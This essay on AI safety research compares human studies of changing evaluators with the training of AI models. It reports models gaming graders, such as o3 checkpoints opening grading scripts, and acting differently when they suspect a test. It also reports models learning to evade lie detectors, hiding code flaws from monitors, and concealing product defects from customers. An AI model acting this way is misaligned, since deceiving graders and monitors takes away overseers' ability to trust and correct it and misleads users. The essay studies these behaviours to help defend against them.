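For decades, researchers have studied how people respond when their evaluators change, but few experiments have varied the graders of an AI model. Some of the human evidence applies directly to models, because it depends on what evaluators can see. The rest depends on what people want, fear or have the means to do, so changing graders may work better or worse on a model in training than on people.

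### What carries over

Ten evaluators offer little more protection than one if they all miss the same thing, as when examiners all like a confident manner or AI judges all reject the same correct answers. The evidence from people may overstate how much using different evaluators helps with trained models. The big audit firms disagree about where a client's risks lie, but AI judges often come from a handful of models that learned from much the same text, and a judge may even be a copy of the model it marks.

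People can prepare for a change they foresee. A model cannot plan for next month's examiner, but it can often tell from the task what will grade its work, since a coding exercise with a folder of tests looks nothing like a request for an essay. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints searched for the grader itself, for example by opening a grading script, in up to a third of attempts. For a model, any clue to the grader's identity works like advance notice, and choosing graders at random does not remove such clues. Results from human lotteries therefore overstate how well random selection would work for models, unless developers also make the graders hard to tell apart.

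Work that no evaluator checks goes unrewarded, however many evaluators there are. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "Potemkin work" for what an AI produces if it tries to do well only where someone might check. Its main example is AI research. Developers can quickly measure whether a new method raises a benchmark score, but not whether a plan for keeping future AI safe is sound. An AI that aimed only to satisfy evaluators could speed up work on new methods while producing safety research that only looks sound. Safety work could also be poor without any gaming, because training offers little practice at tasks that are hard to mark. People do some unmeasured work out of habit or conscience, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed, so here too the evidence from people probably understates the risk with trained models.

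### Motives from outside the test

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the rule that scores an AI to a contract. No contract covers everything, so law, custom and the wish to keep a customer supply the missing terms. For example, a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 understands that the peas must not be rotten, even if this is not written in the contract. An AI may have nothing to supply the terms missing from its scoring rule. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around a group of targets without finishing the race.

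Results from human studies are too optimistic for models to the extent that outside motives like these kept people honest. An auditor may refuse to lie even when lying is safe. But language models also start with some restraint, because they learn from human writing before reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that good behaviour can spread between tasks. Nobody knows how much of this restraint survives heavy training against flawed graders.

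Training also changes a model more than an exam changes a pupil, who still has family, friends and other interests after cramming for a test. Because training changes the model's dispositions, a grader's mistakes and good judgement can both affect how it behaves in unrelated work. Studies of people probably understate both effects.

A person meets perhaps a few dozen examiners, while graders score a model a vast number of times. Suppose a candidate tries a certain trick once in a thousand attempts. Someone who sits 30 exams has about a 3% chance of trying it. A model that makes a million attempts will try it about a thousand times even if nothing encourages it, and each success makes the next attempt more likely. Evidence from people therefore understates the risk from rare tricks. We can also learn little from it about "critical diversity", the point at which reward-seeking takes over in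 the toy model of training, because no person meets enough examiners to approach it.

Some people find gaming shameful, which makes them less likely to do it. In the ten-hour exam example, suppose that bluffing through presentation earns 1.2 points an hour and learning earns 1, but the candidate dislikes bluffing enough to give up 0.3 points an hour to avoid it. Bluffing is then worth only 0.9 points an hour to the candidate, who studies instead. Training that counts only the points would push a model towards bluffing. However, people also cut corners because careful work is tiring, and a model does not tire of checking its answers. In this respect, evidence from people overstates how much models would game, unless developers penalise long answers and so discourage careful work.

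The comparison is also too pessimistic where gaming depended on choosing the evaluator. Companies can hire and pay their auditors, and the Gujarat reform worked partly by ending that arrangement. A model cannot dismiss a strict grader or offer it future business, though it can learn wording that sways the grader. Developers, however, may be in much the same position as the companies, because they often choose and pay for the tests that help decide whether they can release their products. The evidence on conflicts of interest therefore applies to developers with little adjustment.

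People also face consequences after the test. Volkswagen was fined years after its cars passed their tests, and fear of such penalties can keep a company honest. A model's training may be over by then. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after release, an agent with a training cut-off acts without learning, while people do both at once. The developer can withdraw or retrain a model that misbehaves, but this possibility will restrain the model only if training has made it responsive to such threats. Evidence from people therefore overstates how well deterrence would work on models. It may also overstate how readily a model would return to gaming, because schools learned the patterns of each new exam within a few years, whereas a model that has stopped learning cannot. The next model might, and products that remember past conversations make it less clear whether a released model has stopped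 learning.

### Passing a test and changing because of it

A new evaluator can change results through selection, which determines who passes, or through learning, which changes the people being judged. If a company introduces an oral exam and the average mark rises over five years, the staff may have learned more, or those who did badly may have left.

Most of the human studies mix changes in how people behave with changes in which people are involved. When accounts improve after a change of auditor, the managers may have changed their behaviour, or the company may have hired different managers. State test scores depend on which pupils sat the test as well as on what they learned. The interview studies show that people who can guess the criteria get better marks, so employers will tend to select them, but they don't show that interviews taught people to guess. The clearest exceptions are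 studies that compared the same organisation under different conditions, such as an audit firm working under both systems in Gujarat or a hospital in the weeks around an inspection.

Developers can use one test in either way, and the results may be very different. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer with a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass. If the developer saves the test for the end and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer would need between five and six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

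Now suppose the developer trains the model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. The chance that the model is aligned probably stays at about 10%, because training hides the problem instead of fixing it. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who asks strangers in the street to translate "I want a million pounds" will find one, but someone who puts up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will get a person who has looked it up.

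The 50% figure depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of methods worked and aligned models were twice as likely to pass, a model that passed would have about a 2% chance of being aligned. One reader of MacDermott's post also objected that the methods may succeed or fail together, so trying another would help little. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training already includes many rough indicators of alignment, and that some are more useful in training than held back for testing.

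Selection also becomes a form of learning if the developer studies each failure and adjusts the next attempt to pass. MacDermott accepts this, but thinks it distorts a test much less than training on the test directly. The human evidence therefore makes a test that developers use only at the end look less reliable than it is, since pupils and companies nearly always know roughly what is coming. But Redwood Research warns that even pure selection may favour AIs that hide their misbehaviour, if developers repeatedly reject those whose misbehaviour is visible.

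### What training selects for

Selection also happens inside a single training run. In the behavioural selection model, an AI's behaviour is the product of many "cognitive patterns", pieces of computation that each push it towards certain actions. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it, such as an action that scores well. Its starting strength also matters, because training cannot reinforce a pattern that never affects an action. Training may also favour patterns that are simple or fast.

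Suppose a coding model gets a point for every test its program passes, and 3 of the 100 tests contain mistakes. A model whose only goal is to write a correct program scores 97. A model that aims for a high score can get 100. A model with some long-term goal of its own can also get 100, if it does well in training in order to be released and pursue that goal. A model with a patchwork of narrow habits can too, if one of them is to produce whatever output a faulty test requires. These last three models look alike during training but could behave very differently when nobody is scoring them.

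More varied graders put the patchwork at a disadvantage, as in the toy model of training, but they do not help the model whose goal is to write correct programs. It still loses three points because three tests are faulty, and correcting those tests would let it score 100 too. On this account, making graders more accurate favors honest motives more than adding graders does.

The economic models assumed that the candidate wanted marks, but the behavioural selection model does not need that assumption. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains why it is doubtful for an AI. Turner says reward "chisels" habits into a system. When a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already present and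 contributed to the action. Turner asks why an untrained robot would be thinking about reward any more than about the colour of the walls.

Turner also points out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes without making that what people care about most. Similarly, if a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal as for getting the reward. So we cannot infer that an AI wants a high score from the fact that it gets one.

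The objection does not show that a model cannot come to want reward. Turner concedes that a broad curriculum may strengthen thoughts about reward, as variety does in the toy model, but says that wanting reward is only one of the motives that would produce the same behaviour. He also said that he had not yet analysed systems that start out as language models. These systems are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have thoughts about both that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point.

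The o3 results showed that a model's beliefs about its grader can change what it does. They did not show that it values a high score for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it wants approval as a means to something else. If a model games its graders only out of habit, evidence from people who want good marks overstates the problem in one respect, because the model would not look for new tricks when it met an unfamiliar grader.

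### What developers can do that schools cannot

A developer can copy a model and give each copy the same task with one detail changed, so any consistent difference must come from that detail. A school can't do this with a pupil, who will already have seen the exam the second time. The developer can also repeat a training run with different graders, although large runs are expensive, and can change what a copy believes. In the o3 experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs by training on fictional documents, because they thought a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

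Developers can also look inside a model, and nobody can do anything comparable with a finance director. According to the same researchers, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that attention to graders had been raising that reward.

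Finally, developers can keep some graders out of training and use them only as a second measurement. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning) argues that such a check is most useful when it fails in different ways from the checks used in training. Together, these methods let developers detect gaming better than the human evidence suggests, since researchers who study company accounts can't rerun the year with a different auditor.

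### When the model recognises the test

These methods are less reliable if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed thoughts about being in a test and less common when they inserted them. In another experiment, the researchers filtered out examples that showed awareness of testing before a short training run, but the awareness still increased. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might only make this awareness harder to see.

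Even a test for reward-seeking can fail in this way. Højmark and colleagues give a hand-picked example of a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. A tester who saw only the model's choice would have concluded that it was loyal to users.

The evidence on announced inspections applies here, but it is probably too optimistic for AI testing. Hospital inspectors visit a real hospital, whereas AI testers often have to invent a believable situation. Hobbhahn's team had to rebuild one scenario because a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series did not treat the successor they had described as real.

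Training against a check can also spoil it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained small language models with a detector that looked for signs of lying in their internal activity. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that escaped the detector 2, and a lie that it caught −1. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, the average lie is worth

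2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*

A detector that catches 60% of lies makes the average lie worth 0.2 points, so an ordinary liar would do better by telling the truth. But a model that learns by trial and error can find lies that the detector misses. In some of the experiments, models trained this way lied more than 85% of the time.

The models became honest if the detector was accurate enough or if training strongly penalised moving away from the original model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* puts the accuracy threshold somewhere between 70% and 80% of lies caught. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, instead of trying out their own, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. The number of attempts therefore matters, as it did with the rare trick. A check can remain useful after it is used in training, but training against a weak one can make a model better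 at lying.

Combining different checks may help. In an Anthropic experiment that the same essay describes, researchers trained a model to hide security flaws in code. When a monitor checked only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When a monitor checked only the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the flaws were harmless. With both monitors in place, the model could not use its reasoning to hide flaws more successfully without alerting the monitor that read it. This result is more encouraging for variety than the panels of AI judges with shared blind spots, probably because the two monitors checked different things.

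Developers may also be able to repair a check. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. The model had also been given text about a monitor that would look for signs of concealment in its reasoning, and about the threat of being shut down. It denied 55.6% of the defects, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. After further training to make its reasoning easier to monitor, it denied 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to under 2%. The researchers could measure this because they had decided in advance which products had defects, but developers seldom have such a list in ordinary use.
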